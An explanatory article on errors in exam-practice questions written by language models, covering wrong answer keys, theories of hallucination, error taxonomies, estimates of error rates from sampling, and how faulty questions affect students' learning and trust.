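# Errors in exam-practice questions written by language models, and what they do to learners' trust

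## How language models write practice questions, and why the answer key matters

Automatic question generation means using software to write test or practice questions. Older programs filled numbers into patterns that people had written. Researchers, companies and teachers now use large language models (LLMs), programs trained on large amounts of text that write by predicting what comes next. These models can produce a quiz on almost any school subject in seconds. Some of the questions are faulty, meaning that an error in the wording, options, answer key or explanation misleads students or causes their answers to be marked incorrectly.

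Suppose a high-school student is preparing for an Advanced Placement (AP) physics exam, a college-level exam run by the US College Board that can earn credit at many American colleges. A practice app asks how far an object travels in 11 seconds if it starts at 18 metres per second and accelerates at 3 metres per second squared. The student applies s = ut + ½at², gets 198 + 181.5 = 379.5 metres, and picks that option. The app marks the answer wrong and gives 561 metres as correct, which is the result of leaving out the ½. The problem comes from Levelbrook's *Never Trust the Model's Answer Key* (2026), an engineer's note on building assessment software, which names a dropped ½, a wrong sign and a unit error as faults of model-written keys. The note is one practitioner's account and gives no count of how often such faults occur.

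A multiple-choice question has a *stem*, which poses the problem, a *key*, which is the option the system marks as correct, and *distractors*, which are wrong options meant to look plausible to a student who has not mastered the material. Practice products usually add an *explanation*. Good distractors for the physics problem would be 198 metres (for a student who ignores the acceleration), 181.5 metres (for one who ignores the starting speed) and 561 metres. The problem's stem is sound and its four options are well chosen, but the system has marked a distractor as the key.

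Wang and Katsaggelos (2026), in *Hallucination-Free Automatic Question & Answer Generation for Intuitive Learning*, represent a whole question as a tuple (q, C, a, e) of the question, its four answer choices, the answer and the explanation. Each part can be wrong on its own, and two parts can contradict each other, as when the working in the explanation gives 379.5 metres but the keyed answer is 561. Wang and Katsaggelos sort such errors into four types, including false facts and unsolvable problems.

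### One pass from stem to explanation

The simplest way to get a practice question is to ask a model for the stem, four options, the correct letter and an explanation all at once. The model writes its reply one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given all the text so far, and the software picks one of the likely ones. The stem comes first, then the options, then the letter marked as correct.

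The model produces the answer letter the same way as every other token. It may do something like the calculation internally, and on familiar problems the most likely letter is usually correct, but no separate step calculates the distance and checks it against the marked option. The explanation typically comes after the letter. Once the text has given 561 metres as the answer, a smooth derivation of that figure is a likely continuation.

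Developers can improve on this by having the model write out its working before it answers, as "reasoning" models do by default. The effect can be large. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out letter by letter and reliably answered 1.

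Wang and Katsaggelos point out, though, that flawed working can lead to a wrong conclusion with nothing outside the model to catch it. They also argue that long reasoning by top models costs too much for cheap products that generate questions in bulk. Their own system runs on GPT-4.1-nano, which they list at $0.10 per million tokens, against $1.10 for the reasoning model o3-mini. Wang's company sells such practice questions, so the argument is partly commercial, and token prices keep falling. Still, the cost difference explains why a student may get questions from a much weaker model than the best one available.

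The more dependable remedy is to compute or check the answer key separately. A few lines of code can do this for the physics problem. Where no formula exists, a second request to a model can check the key. Isley, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams*, generated tests for 71 college classes with o3-mini, used the same model in a separate role to judge whether each key was right, and discarded every question where the judge disagreed with the key. A student who asks a chatbot for practice questions usually hasn't set up such a check.

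### Why the wrong answers sound confident

A wrong answer key reads like a correct one. *Hallucination* is the usual word for fluent model output that is false, fabricated or self-contradictory, and here it means any such error in a question, its options, key or explanation. Kalai and colleagues, at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, trace hallucinations to two stages of training.

In the first stage, pretraining, developers fit the model to an enormous body of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the company's plain-language summary of the research, notes that this text has no true or false labels, so the model gets only examples of fluent language. False sentences in the text cause some errors, but Kalai and colleagues prove that errors would arise even if every sentence were true.

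The proof compares writing with judging. Take a pile of statements, half of them valid and half random plausible errors, and sort them by whether the model gives each a probability above a certain threshold. Any language model can serve as a judge in this way, so its failures at judging set a floor under its failures at writing:

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in judging) − |V|/|E| − δ

|V| is the number of valid statements and |E| the number of plausible errors. The ratio is small when there are many more wrong answers than right ones, as with a birthday, which has 364 wrong dates. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities are off at the threshold, and ordinary pretraining pushes it towards zero. That leaves the judging term. If nothing in the training text lets a model tell true statements from false ones, it will judge them badly and therefore write falsehoods.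 For arbitrary facts, the minimum error rate is roughly the share of facts that appear only once in training. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

Most of an AP syllabus, unlike a list of birthdays, consists of facts that appear often in training text, such as the stages of mitosis, and large models seldom get these wrong. The result matters more for incidental details, such as the date of a minor treaty in a wrong answer choice or the findings of a study cited in the question. Arithmetic slips have a different cause in the same analysis, which is that some models are poor at the task, as DeepSeek-V3 was at counting letters. Neither argument gives an error rate for practice questions, because the bound describes a model fresh from pretraining, and developers change the model a great deal afterwards.

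That further work, post-training, ought to remove confident falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues argue that it falls short because of how the field keeps score. Nearly all the benchmarks they examined award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of success then beats an admission of ignorance. OpenAI illustrates this with SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

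| Model | Declined to answer | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% |

o4-mini ranks first on a leaderboard that counts only right answers, although it was wrong almost three times as often. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each test question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so guessing raises the expected score only above 90% confidence. Human exams have used milder versions of this rule, and AP exams once penalised wrong answers.

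Language models are probably more likely to guess when they write practice questions, because the format requires an answer key and has no place for "I don't know". A model that would decline to answer a hard question from a user still has to choose a letter when it writes the question itself.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) gives two explanations for hallucination besides the statistical one. The first is a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input, and the second is the finding that training on human ratings favours answers that agree with the rater. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is not inevitable, because a program with a database of questions and answers and a calculator would never hallucinate if it returned "I don't know" to everything else.

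### The older method: templates

Testing organisations and researchers have long used something close to that program. Isley and colleagues describe the traditional approach to automatic generation as a pattern that people vet and software fills in. In their simplest example, a + b = ?, the software supplies values for a and b. A template for the physics problem would hold the sentence with three gaps, the formula for the distance, and perhaps three wrong formulas for the distractors. The software could then produce a thousand versions, drawing new numbers and computing the key from the formula each time. A mistake in the formula would spoil all of them, but a reviewer could find it by checking the one template.

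The drawback of templates is their narrow range. They suit problems with a formula behind them but are poorly suited to history or literature, and a student who has seen five versions of the same pattern has learned to recognise it. Language models remove that restriction and can fit questions to a particular teacher's syllabus, as Isley and colleagues did with them. But they also remove the step in which a person approves the rule that produces the answer key. The two methods can be combined. Levelbrook has the model propose a new scenario and new numbers, then uses code to compute the answer.

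### Who wants the questions and who supplies them

Good questions are scarce because they are slow to write. Isley and colleagues note that a suitable exam can take an instructor hours or even days. When they looked for expert-written questions to compare with their own, statistics was one of the only subjects where they found suitable ones. They chose a 2012 AP Statistics practice exam, which had 24 multiple-choice questions that didn't need figures or tables.

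Students can now ask generative AI for as many practice questions as they want. *U.S. High School Students' Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Adair, Howell and colleagues, 2025) analyses College Board surveys in which the share of US high-school students using generative AI for schoolwork rose from 79% to 84% between January and May 2025. When students were asked in October 2024 what AI was good for in learning, 36% chose testing their knowledge or skills and 30% chose practising skills. *How Teens Are Using AI* (Langreo and Baker, 2026) reports a later survey of 3,000 students aged 13 to 18, in which 39% used AI to make practice flashcards and 61% used it to find answers to homework.

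Most of this happens in general chatbots. Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026) found that 68% of American teenagers who use AI for schoolwork use multi-purpose tools such as ChatGPT or Gemini, and 14% use purpose-built tutors such as Khan Academy's Khanmigo. General chatbots are also adding features like those of purpose-built tutors. According to Google's *Keep your SAT prep on track with practice tests in Gemini* (2026), Gemini offers free full-length practice tests for the SAT, the US college-admission test, based on vetted material from the Princeton Review, a test-preparation publisher. A student who asks a chatbot for ten AP Biology questions in an ordinary conversation gets questions without that kind of vetted source.

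Teachers also supply AI-written questions. The Chartered College of Teaching's *From novelty to normal*, a British account of AI use in 2026, lists quizzes (64%) and test materials (54%) as typical uses among secondary teachers. Ash and Senseman's *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use* reports that, in a survey of 2,069 US public-school teachers in early 2026, only 18% had received any formal guidance on AI.

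### What a wrong key does that a wrong chat answer does not

A student who gets a false answer from a chatbot can weigh it, ask again or look it up. With a practice question, the student answers first and the software marks the answer. The app with the faulty physics key penalises everyone who solved the problem correctly and rewards everyone who forgot the ½. Students are also used to the marker being right in a test, and Isley and colleagues warn that students are especially likely to absorb what they read in educational material, even when it is wrong.

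A chat answer normally reaches one person, while a question in a bank is reused with many students. If 5,000 students get a question whose key lists the wrong letter, and 3,000 of them solve it, the app marks 3,000 correct solutions wrong. Textbooks and human-written question banks also contain wrong keys, and a practice score does not affect the real exam grade. But with a language model, many more new keys can reach students before anyone has looked at them.

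Alpha School, an American chain of private schools that uses software for much of its teaching, is a disputed example. 404 Media's *Students Are Being Treated Like Guinea Pigs* reported, based on former employees and leaked internal documents, that faulty AI-generated lessons sometimes did "more harm than good". In WBUR's *Investigation finds faulty lesson plans and unhappy students* (2026), the reporter, Emanuel Maiberg, described illogical multiple-choice questions, and the company strongly disputed the report's claims. Neither account establishes how common the bad questions were. Scientific American's *Alpha School wants AI to teach a billion kids. Should it?* notes that as software scales, so do its mistakes. The chain planned to grow to roughly 50 campuses in the autumn of 2026.

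### Trust and reliance

*Trust* is the learner's belief that the system is right, while *reliance* is acting on what it says without checking. The physics student who sees 561 metres and concludes that the formula must have no ½ in it both trusts the app and relies on it. Another student might trust the app and still rework the problem out of habit. A third might doubt the key but memorise it anyway because the exam is tomorrow.

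Surveys show trust and reliance diverging on a larger scale. In the College Board's October 2024 survey, 60% of high-school students worried about AI spreading wrong information, yet use for schoolwork kept rising the following spring. Among the teenagers in Common Sense Media's sample who use AI for schoolwork, 25% sometimes use its answers unchanged, and 43% finish an assignment and then ask AI whether their answer is correct. Students who do this are using the model as an answer key even when it did not write the question, and Common Sense Media leaves open how accurate such checks are.

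## Deciding what counts as an error

The share of faulty questions depends on which defects count as errors. In *Personalized AI Practice Replicates Learning Rate Regularity at Scale*, Beauchesne, Maroti and colleagues (2026) asked eight AP teachers to rate 446 exercises from Campus AI, their company's test-preparation app, which writes exercises with language models and filters them automatically. The teachers called 2.2% incorrect and 5.6% confusing, found several valid answers in 3.6%, and thought 2.0% irrelevant. Counting only the incorrect exercises gives an error rate of 2.2%. Adding those with several valid answers raises it to 5.8%, and adding the confusing ones as well raises it to 11.4%.

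The 5.8% clearly belong in the count, because those exercises can mislead a student or mark their answer wrongly. An irrelevant exercise wastes time but teaches nothing false. A confusing one could count as an error if its wording might push a student who knows the material towards a wrong option. Teachers disagree about such cases. On the 37 exercises that more than one teacher rated, agreement was only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.54, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

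### Four types of error

Wang and Katsaggelos based their four error types on failures they had seen in automatic question generation. For each type, they define a test that gives 1 if the error is present and 0 if it is absent.

An explanation can contradict the answer key. Suppose a chemistry question asks how many moles of water are in 36 grams. The explanation divides 36 by 18 to get 2, but the key is 4. The test H₁ returns 1 when the explanation does not entail the keyed answer, as in this example.

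A question can also be impossible to answer. Let A_valid be the set of answers that are actually correct. H₂ equals 1 unless this set has exactly one member. "What is the area of a triangle with sides of 5 cm and 8 cm?" has no valid answer, because the area also depends on the angle between them. "Which number satisfies x² = 9?" has two valid answers if both 3 and −3 are among the options.

Other work divides the impossible questions further. *Let's Verify Math Questions Step by Step* (2025) distinguishes between a single invalid condition (a probability of 1.4), conditions that cannot all hold (a rectangle with a perimeter of 20 cm and an area of 30 cm²), and missing information, as in the triangle question. *CoDiQ* (2026), which describes a method for generating difficult questions, also counts questions with ambiguous wording or text that breaks off midway as unsolvable. These distinctions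 help whoever repairs the question, since a missing angle needs a different fix from an impossible rectangle.

To check for factual errors, Wang and Katsaggelos break the explanation into separate claims and compare them with a knowledge base K, a collection of established facts. H₃ is 1 if any claim is absent from K. Suppose a US history question asks which amendment gave women the vote. The key correctly gives the Nineteenth, but the explanation says it was ratified in 1919. H₃ would be 1, because Congress passed the amendment in 1919 but the states completed ratification in 1920.

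The last type is a mathematical error. In an example question, a shop raises an $80 price by 25% and then cuts the new price by 25%. According to the explanation, the two changes cancel out, and the answer key is $80. The correct answer is $75, because the cut applies to $100. H₄ is 1 if the conclusion of any reasoning step differs from the correct result.

The overall score is a weighted sum:

H = w₁H₁ + w₂H₂ + w₃H₃ + w₄H₄, with w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄ = 1

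With equal weights, the chemistry question, which has a wrong answer key, and the history question, which has a date one year out in an otherwise sound explanation, both score 0.25. Wang and Katsaggelos intend the score to reflect severity, but each test is scored only 0 or 1, so severity can affect the score only through the weights, and they give no values for these. An explanation with five false claims also scores the same as one with a single false claim.

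*Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026) uses a graded alternative in which a model scores each question on 24 criteria from 1 (fundamentally broken) to 5 (no issues), with 3 for problems that could affect learning. This separates minor errors from serious ones, but judges must agree on where a 2 ends and a 3 begins, as well as on whether there is an error at all.

### What the four tests miss

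*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a test of language models on statistics exams in which the researchers rechecked every question that at most one model had answered correctly. They found two wrong keys among the 25 multiple-choice questions of a human-written high-school exam. One key was "neither type of inference" where the right answer was population inference. The other listed three sampling methods in the wrong order.

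Suppose a language model had written either question and added a fluent explanation supporting the wrong key. H₁ would give 0, because the explanation and the key agree. H₂ would also give 0, because exactly one option is valid, even though it is not the keyed one. Only H₃ and H₄ could then catch the error, and they need the relevant fact in the knowledge base or the correct result from somewhere else. None of the formulas directly tests whether the keyed answer is the valid one. This is easy to fix, because anyone who can work out A_valid for H₂ can also check that A_valid = {a}, meaning that the keyed answer a is the only valid option.

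H₃ has a different weakness. It treats any claim missing from the reference source as false, so it doesn't distinguish claims the source contradicts from claims it doesn't cover. If K is a course textbook that never mentions that mitochondria have their own ribosomes, a correct explanation that includes this fact counts as an error. Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026) make the distinction in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*. At MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, they run one check for verifiably false claims and another for ungrounded ones.

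The strict rule may still suit a company that can tolerate discarding good questions, but it is a poor measure of how many questions are wrong, because the count rises whenever the reference source is incomplete. It also misses some errors because it checks only the explanation, so a false question stem such as one beginning "After Napoleon won the Battle of Waterloo" would pass.

Questions without options create further ways to mis-mark a student. The key to a fill-in-the-blank question has to list every acceptable answer, or a student who types a suitable word that isn't listed loses the mark. In *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) had independent models review English questions for US grades 1 to 12 that their own system had generated. The main fault reported in fill-in-the-blank questions that their original evaluator had passed was an incomplete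 key, which GPT-5.1 cited for 12 of the 13 such questions it rejected.

Marking can be wrong even when the answer key is right. Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025), in *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?*, studied feedback that GPT-4 gave on a statistics mock exam in Munich. One question asked students to interpret a regression coefficient of 0.3021. Ten students correctly wrote that people spend 0.3021 euros more on holidays for each extra euro of income, and GPT-4 told them that the right figure was 30 cents.

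### Errors that come together

The evidence suggests that the four types are not independent, although Wang and Katsaggelos call them so and conclude that minimising H amounts to minimising each part separately. In *When AI Evaluates Its Own Work* (Geisler and Kortemeyer, 2026), a physics instructor labelled 543 problems that a chatbot had generated for students at ETH Zurich. Problems with a correct solution also tended to be solvable (a rank correlation of 0.51, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one) and to contain all the necessary information (0.39). Some of this follows from the definitions, because an unsolvable problem cannot have a correct solution. A single expert gave all the labels, so their overall impression of a problem may also have strengthened the link.

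Because the error types overlap, adding their counts can overstate the number of faulty questions. If 10 questions in a set of 100 are unsolvable, 10 contain a mathematical error and 6 of these have both faults, then 14 questions are faulty, but adding the two counts gives 20. The overlap matters less for deciding whether a single question is fit for use, since the question has to pass all four tests either way.

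Repairs also cast doubt on the idea that faults can be dealt with separately. Moore and Diana (2026), in *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items*, review an experiment in which three language models rewrote flawed questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. The share with two or more flaws fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but 56% to 68% of the rewritten questions had a new flaw. Software detected the flaws, most of which concerned the writing, so the result does not carry over directly to wrong answer keys. It does suggest that a question needs a full check after every repair. Wang and Katsaggelos seem to accept this, since their system uses information about which errors tend to occur together.

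Sorting errors into types is unreliable. Chen and colleagues first labelled rejected questions with a rule that searched the evaluator's comments for keywords, then had a model relabel 450 of them using the same comments and definitions. The two methods agreed poorly (kappa 0.27). The keyword rule flagged poor distractors in 90.7% of the rejected multiple-choice questions and the model in 22.0%, apparently because comments on a multiple-choice question nearly always mention the distractors, whatever is wrong with it. The model also judged that 21% to 43% of the failures, depending on the format, fitted none of the ten categories. A claim that one type of error is the most common therefore needs to be checked with a second labeller. The types are more useful for showing question writers what to fix than for ranking errors by frequency.

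### A case from GPT-5.2

Geisler and Kortemeyer give an example that is harder to classify than any of the four above. They asked GPT-5.2 Thinking, an OpenAI reasoning model, for a physics problem about a toy car on a loop-the-loop. In the problem it wrote, a car with a mass of 0.20 kg starts from rest at a height h on a frictionless track and runs into a vertical loop with a radius R of 0.40 m. There are three main parts:

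- Part (a) asks for the lowest starting height at which the car stays on the track. At the top of the loop, the car's weight mg and the push of the track, called the normal force N, both point down towards the centre, so N + mg = mv²/R. The car only just stays on when N = 0, which gives v² = gR. Conservation of energy then gives h = 2.5R = 1.00 m.
- Part (b) asks for the speed at the top when the car starts from 1.50 m. The top is 0.80 m above the bottom, so v² = 2 × 9.81 × 0.70 = 13.7, and v is about 3.7 m/s.
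- Part (c) asks for the normal force at that point. N = mv²/R − mg = 6.87 − 1.96, or about 4.9 newtons.

All three parts are sound, and GPT-5.2 solved them correctly. The trouble is in a harder, optional extension, which adds friction inside the loop, with a coefficient of 0.10, and asks how much higher the car must start. Students may take the normal force in the loop to be mg + mv²/R and use the full circumference, 2πR, as the distance.

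That formula is correct at the bottom of the loop, where the track has to hold the car up as well as turn it. As the car climbs, its weight adds less and less to the force on the track, and at the top the weight has to be subtracted. For a start at 1.50 m, the formula gives 6.87 + 1.96, or about 8.8 newtons, at the top. The correct value is 4.9 newtons, which the student has just found in part (c).

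The effect on the final answer is large. With speeds taken from the frictionless track, the instructions lead to a start about 1.0 m higher than in part (a). With the correct force, and with friction counted only as far as the top, where the car could fall, the start is less than half a metre higher. When Geisler and Kortemeyer asked for a justification, the model replied that the approximation makes the integral easier. They agree but still judge the extension physically invalid.

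An approximation should be close to the truth where it is used, and the extension is 80% too high at the point that decides whether the car falls. That is too far off even for a question that asks only for an estimate. Students who notice the conflict with part (c) and use the correct force will get a different answer from the one the instructions lead to, while those who miss it may take the wrong formula into the exam.

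The four tests could easily miss this error. The false formula is in the question itself, and H₃ covers only the explanation. The instructions lead to a single number, and an explanation that followed them would agree with the key. H₄ would catch the error only if whoever supplied the correct result had ignored the hint. Geisler and Kortemeyer's own list of labels does cover the error, under misleading extra information.

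The error rate in this example also depends on what is counted. Three of the four parts are good, so the rate is 100% by problem and 25% by part. Deleting the extension would leave a usable exercise.

### Errors and weak writing

A question can be bad without containing an error. Suppose a biology question asks which of four things makes most of a cell's ATP, the molecule that carries its energy, and the options are the mitochondrion and three things that obviously have nothing to do with cells. The answer key is correct and students won't learn anything false from the question, but they can answer it without knowing any biology.

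Generated questions are often badly written in less absurd ways. Earlier studies found that they dwell on isolated facts and have distractors that students can easily rule out. The 2026 paper *Cognitively Diverse Multiple-Choice Question Generation* compares GPT-5 with ReQUESTA, a system in which several components share the work of writing a question. Experts rated ReQUESTA's questions as closer to the main ideas of the source text and its distractors as better, but they found some of its more demanding questions less clear. Trying to make a question deeper can thus make it ambiguous, and an ambiguous question may have two defensible answers.

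Moore and Diana examine a checklist of 19 writing flaws that researchers use to screen multiple-choice questions. In one reference set, human raters attached 356 flaw labels to 271 questions. They marked 59 questions because the correct option was the longest, which gives it away, and 31 for implausible wrong options. Only 12 had more than one correct answer, the one flaw on the list that always makes a single-answer question faulty. Moore and Diana point out that simply counting labels gives a grammatical clue the same weight as a second correct answer.

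Whether a feature of a question counts as a defect can depend on context. Words such as "always" and "never" often give away a wrong option in a history question but may be correct in a mathematical statement. An easy question can be the right choice for checking whether a student is ready for the next topic. *Enhancing Student Learning with LLM-Generated Retrieval Practice Questions* (2025) lists a question with no correct option among the same defects as one whose distractors all contain a negation.

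Weak writing still does some damage. Moore and Diana cite an analysis of 7,126 science and mathematics questions, in which questions whose longest option was correct tended to be easier and to separate stronger from weaker students less well. In another analysis, students took 14% to 29% longer over questions with confusing wording. Neither study shows that the flaw caused the difference, since harder subjects may need longer sentences. A practice score from such questions is a poorer guide to the coming exam, but the questions don't harm the student's knowledge of the subject.

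Faulty questions and weak ones therefore need separate counts. A question can be treated as faulty if a student who knows the material could lose the mark, or if one who doesn't could come away believing something false. If neither could happen, the question is only weak. Yang and Li (2026), in *Taxonomy-Targeted Error Generation for Quantitative Reasoning*, make a similar distinction when classifying students' mistakes, leaving out two categories because they describe answers that are clumsy but correct.

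### Ranking errors by harm

Faulty questions differ in how much damage they do, and the type of error only roughly predicts how much. Herklotz and colleagues divide the mistakes in GPT-4's feedback by whether students are likely to notice them. A student who writes 0.3021 euros and is corrected to 30 cents will usually see what has happened and be annoyed. In another exercise, a variable recorded only whether a household had children, but 30 pieces of feedback treated it as the number of children. Beginners are unlikely to notice that mistake in an explanation that reads well.

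Herklotz and colleagues expect convincing errors to do more lasting harm than errors students notice, which might even strengthen their grasp of the material. They did not measure what the students learned, so this is the judgement of experienced teachers. The effect also depends on the student, since one who is unsure of the answer may doubt a correct solution because of an error that a classmate would dismiss.

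Combining their distinction with the question of whether the student loses a mark gives a rough order, from most to least harmful:

| Fault | Example | Effect on the student |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong key with an explanation that supports it | The $80 price | Loses the mark for $75, then reads a convincing false reason |
| False statement about something the exam tests | The normal force in the loop | May learn it without any reason for doubt |
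| Wrong key with an explanation that contradicts it | The moles of water | Loses the mark, but can find the mistake by reading on |
| No valid answer, or several | The triangle; x² = 9 | Loses time and perhaps the mark, and often suspects the question |
| False incidental detail | The 1919 ratification | May remember a wrong date that the exam is unlikely to ask for |

Which errors matter most can depend on the circumstances. Many apps show an explanation only when the student asks for one, which makes a wrong answer key much harder to detect. In a timed practice test, an unsolvable question can take several minutes away from later questions. The number of students who see a question also matters, so a wrong date in a question bank with 50,000 users may deserve attention before a wrong key in a quiz for one class.

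Rohlfs and colleagues' ranking for MagicSchool, a deployed product, places factual errors in the most serious of four categories, alongside failures of student safety. Mathematical errors fall under output quality, with responses that break off early. The company would use a check in the top category only if it caught all of its deliberately severe test cases, while checks in the other categories needed to catch just enough of theirs. The mathematical check also caught all of its cases.

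That order is hard to defend for exam practice in physics or chemistry, though it may suit a company whose products include lesson planners and writing feedback. A wrong number in the key loses a student the mark just as a false fact does, and a smooth derivation of that number can also teach the wrong method.

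## Estimating how many questions are wrong

Once a team has defined what counts as a faulty question, it can estimate a question bank's error rate from a random sample. Experts work through the sampled questions, and the team reports the share they find faulty, with an interval that shows how far off that figure could be by chance.

The sample of questions checked for errors should match what students see. If an app filters its questions, the sample should come from those that pass the filter. If students see algebra questions three times as often as geometry questions, the sample should have the same ratio. The first 50 questions in a database are a poor sample because they may all come from one topic, and models make more mistakes on some topics than on others.

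### Solving the question before seeing the key

Experts should solve each question before they look at the key. In *VeriMath* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), language models wrote mathematics questions for Vietnam's Grade 12 curriculum, and mathematics educators reviewed them. The educators did not know which model had written a question, but they saw its official answer and solution, which could have influenced their judgment.

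One question asks for the plane that passes through the point (1, −2, 3) and contains the line x/2 = y/(−1) = z/4. The key is option A, 5x − 2y − 3z = 0. A student who finds a vector perpendicular to the plane can get (−5, 2, 3), which leads to option C, −5x + 2y + 3z = 0. This is option A multiplied by −1, so both equations describe the same plane. The question has two correct answers, and the app would mark option C wrong.

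Two reviewers still rated the question mathematically correct. They rejected it for low clarity, and the problems Nguyen and colleagues list are in its formatting and working. A reviewer who had solved it without seeing the key could easily have chosen C and noticed that the key gave a different answer. When an expert's answer differs from the key, a second expert should decide which is right, since experts also make mistakes.

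Having a model solve the questions is far cheaper than having people do it, but the model's own mistakes then affect the estimate. In *Assessing AI in Introductory Physics Problem Solving* (2026), researchers used GPT-5 to mark 6,015 solutions to textbook physics problems, checked 600 of the marks themselves, and found 14 wrong (2.3%). Suppose a model checks 1,000 questions, 10 of them faulty, and wrongly rejects 2.3% of the sound ones. It would reject about 23 of the 990 sound questions. Even if it caught all 10 faulty ones, the estimated error rate would be 3.3% instead of 1%. People therefore need to check the questions a model rejects and a sample of those it passes.

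### What a sample can rule out

A question bank can contain errors even if a sample of 300 questions has none. If 1% of the questions in a large bank were faulty, the chance of drawing 300 sound ones would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A clean sample of 300 therefore rules out error rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but a rate of 0.5% would still be plausible. As a rule of thumb, a clean sample of n questions rules out rates above about 3/n with the same confidence.

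The same reasoning applies when the experts do find errors. AP teachers called 10 of Campus AI's 446 exercises (2.2%) incorrect, which gives a 95% interval of about 1% to 4%. Including exercises with several valid answers raises the rate to 5.8%, with an interval of about 4% to 8%. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many questions.

These intervals cover only sampling error. They don't account for disagreement between judges, which was considerable at Campus AI, or for faults that every judge misses.

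Small samples are also a problem for the human-written exams used as a benchmark. *Beyond Accuracy* reports wrong keys for two of the 25 questions in one exam (8%, with a confidence interval of 1% to 26%). The researchers found no wrong keys in the 48 multiple-choice questions of two other exams. One bad exam is therefore weak evidence about human-written exams in general.

### What one student is likely to meet

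A low error rate can still mean that most students get a faulty question. If a share p of the questions is faulty and a student answers n of them, the chance that all n are sound is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of meeting at least one faulty question is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Error rate | 10 questions | 50 questions | 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 6% | 26% | 70% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
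| 2% | 18% | 64% | 98% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | over 99.9% |

The lowest rate, 0.6%, is the correction rate for a set of human-written medical questions. Fifty questions is a realistic amount of practice, since students in Beauchesne and colleagues' Campus AI data averaged about 51 attempts each (366,127 attempts by 7,161 students) after the researchers removed skills with fewer than five attempts. At an error rate of 2.2%, 67% of students would meet at least one faulty question in 50, and at 5.8%, 95% would.

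The formula holds only if faults are scattered independently through the bank. If all the faulty questions in a physics bank are about circuits, a student revising mechanics gets none and a student revising circuits gets several. The average number of faulty questions per student is still n × p, which is one for 50 questions with an error rate of 2%.

If a school wants at most a 10% chance that a set of 50 questions contains a faulty one, it needs an error rate of no more than about 0.2%. To show with 95% confidence that a question bank meets this standard, experts would have to solve about 1,400 questions and find no errors. That is three times as many exercises as Campus AI's teachers rated.

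### Rates that researchers have measured

Published figures run from about 1% to 24%. The models and subjects differ, and so does what the judges counted.

Nguyen and colleagues used two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Each model checked and repaired its own drafts, and the system accepted a draft for 47 of the 50 questions requested from each. The educators then reviewed 44 questions by Qwen3-8B and 39 by gpt-oss-20b and rated 95.5% and 93.6% of them correct, which gives error rates of 4.5% and 6.4%. The samples are small, so the confidence interval for Qwen3-8B's error rate runs from 0.6% to 15%. The educators also counted the plane question as correct.

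The educators passed about 56% of the questions as ready for an exam. To pass, a question also needed at least 4 out of 5 for clarity and for matching the required level, so some rejected questions were weak rather than faulty. However, the reviewers' notes suggest more faults than the correctness ratings do. Reviewers marked a wrong answer twice and an invalid problem statement 14 times. If each of those 14 marks refers to a different question, 17% of the questions had an invalid problem statement, about three times the rate that the correctness ratings imply. The share would be lower if two reviewers marked the same question, which may have happened in some cases.

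Lipow and Rowe (2025), in *Not Ready for Prime Time*, got worse results at the US Naval Postgraduate School. They tested four models of under 8 gigabytes each, small enough for an ordinary graphics card, on questions for an introductory course in artificial intelligence. About 5% of the multiple-choice output was nonsensical or off topic. They judged 8% of the multiple-choice questions and 24% of the true/false questions unusable. The answer to 78% of the true/false questions was "true", so a student could score 78% by choosing "true" every time. They found no fill-in-the-blank question totally unusable, although 15% gave away their own answers.

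The most common problem in the multiple-choice questions was ambiguity. One question asked which algorithm is commonly used for text classification and marked a type of neural network as correct, but two of the other options, naive Bayes and support vector machines, are also common choices. When Lipow and Rowe put the question to all four models, they did not all choose the same answer. Another question was years out of date because it assumed that AI is not commonly used to create art. Lipow and Rowe conclude that question generation is unreliable, but they accept that the size limit on their models may be part of the reason.

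Some published figures on question quality are not error rates. In *A Cross-Disciplinary Study Evaluating the Effectiveness of GenAI-Created Multiple Choice Questions*, Perich and Rajasekhar (2026) class 77.7% of 1,252 questions as ready for the classroom. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the questions, on computing, data science and mathematics, for textbooks from zyBooks, the publisher Perich and Rajasekhar work for. A question counted as ready if software found at most one of the writing flaws on a standard checklist and GPT-4.1-mini judged that the question matched the textbook's learning objectives.

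The accuracy part of the checklist covers only absolute words such as "always" and questions with more than one correct answer. No step compares the answer key with an independent solution, so a well-worded question with a wrong key could count as classroom-ready. The question "What does an expression in programming always produce?" loses a point for accuracy because it contains "always". By this measure, the model's questions failed on accuracy more often than expert-written ones, which failed 1.1% of the time.

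Some of the lowest estimates come from using language models as judges. In *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research*, judges from Google and OpenAI rated between 1% and 2% of roughly 2,100 model-written questions as having serious problems, along with 1.4% to 2% of real SAT questions. The scores alone can't show whether a few SAT questions are seriously flawed or the judges raise false alarms at about that rate. Both judges also gave the model-written questions higher average scores than the SAT questions, but this may only reflect a bias toward model-written text.

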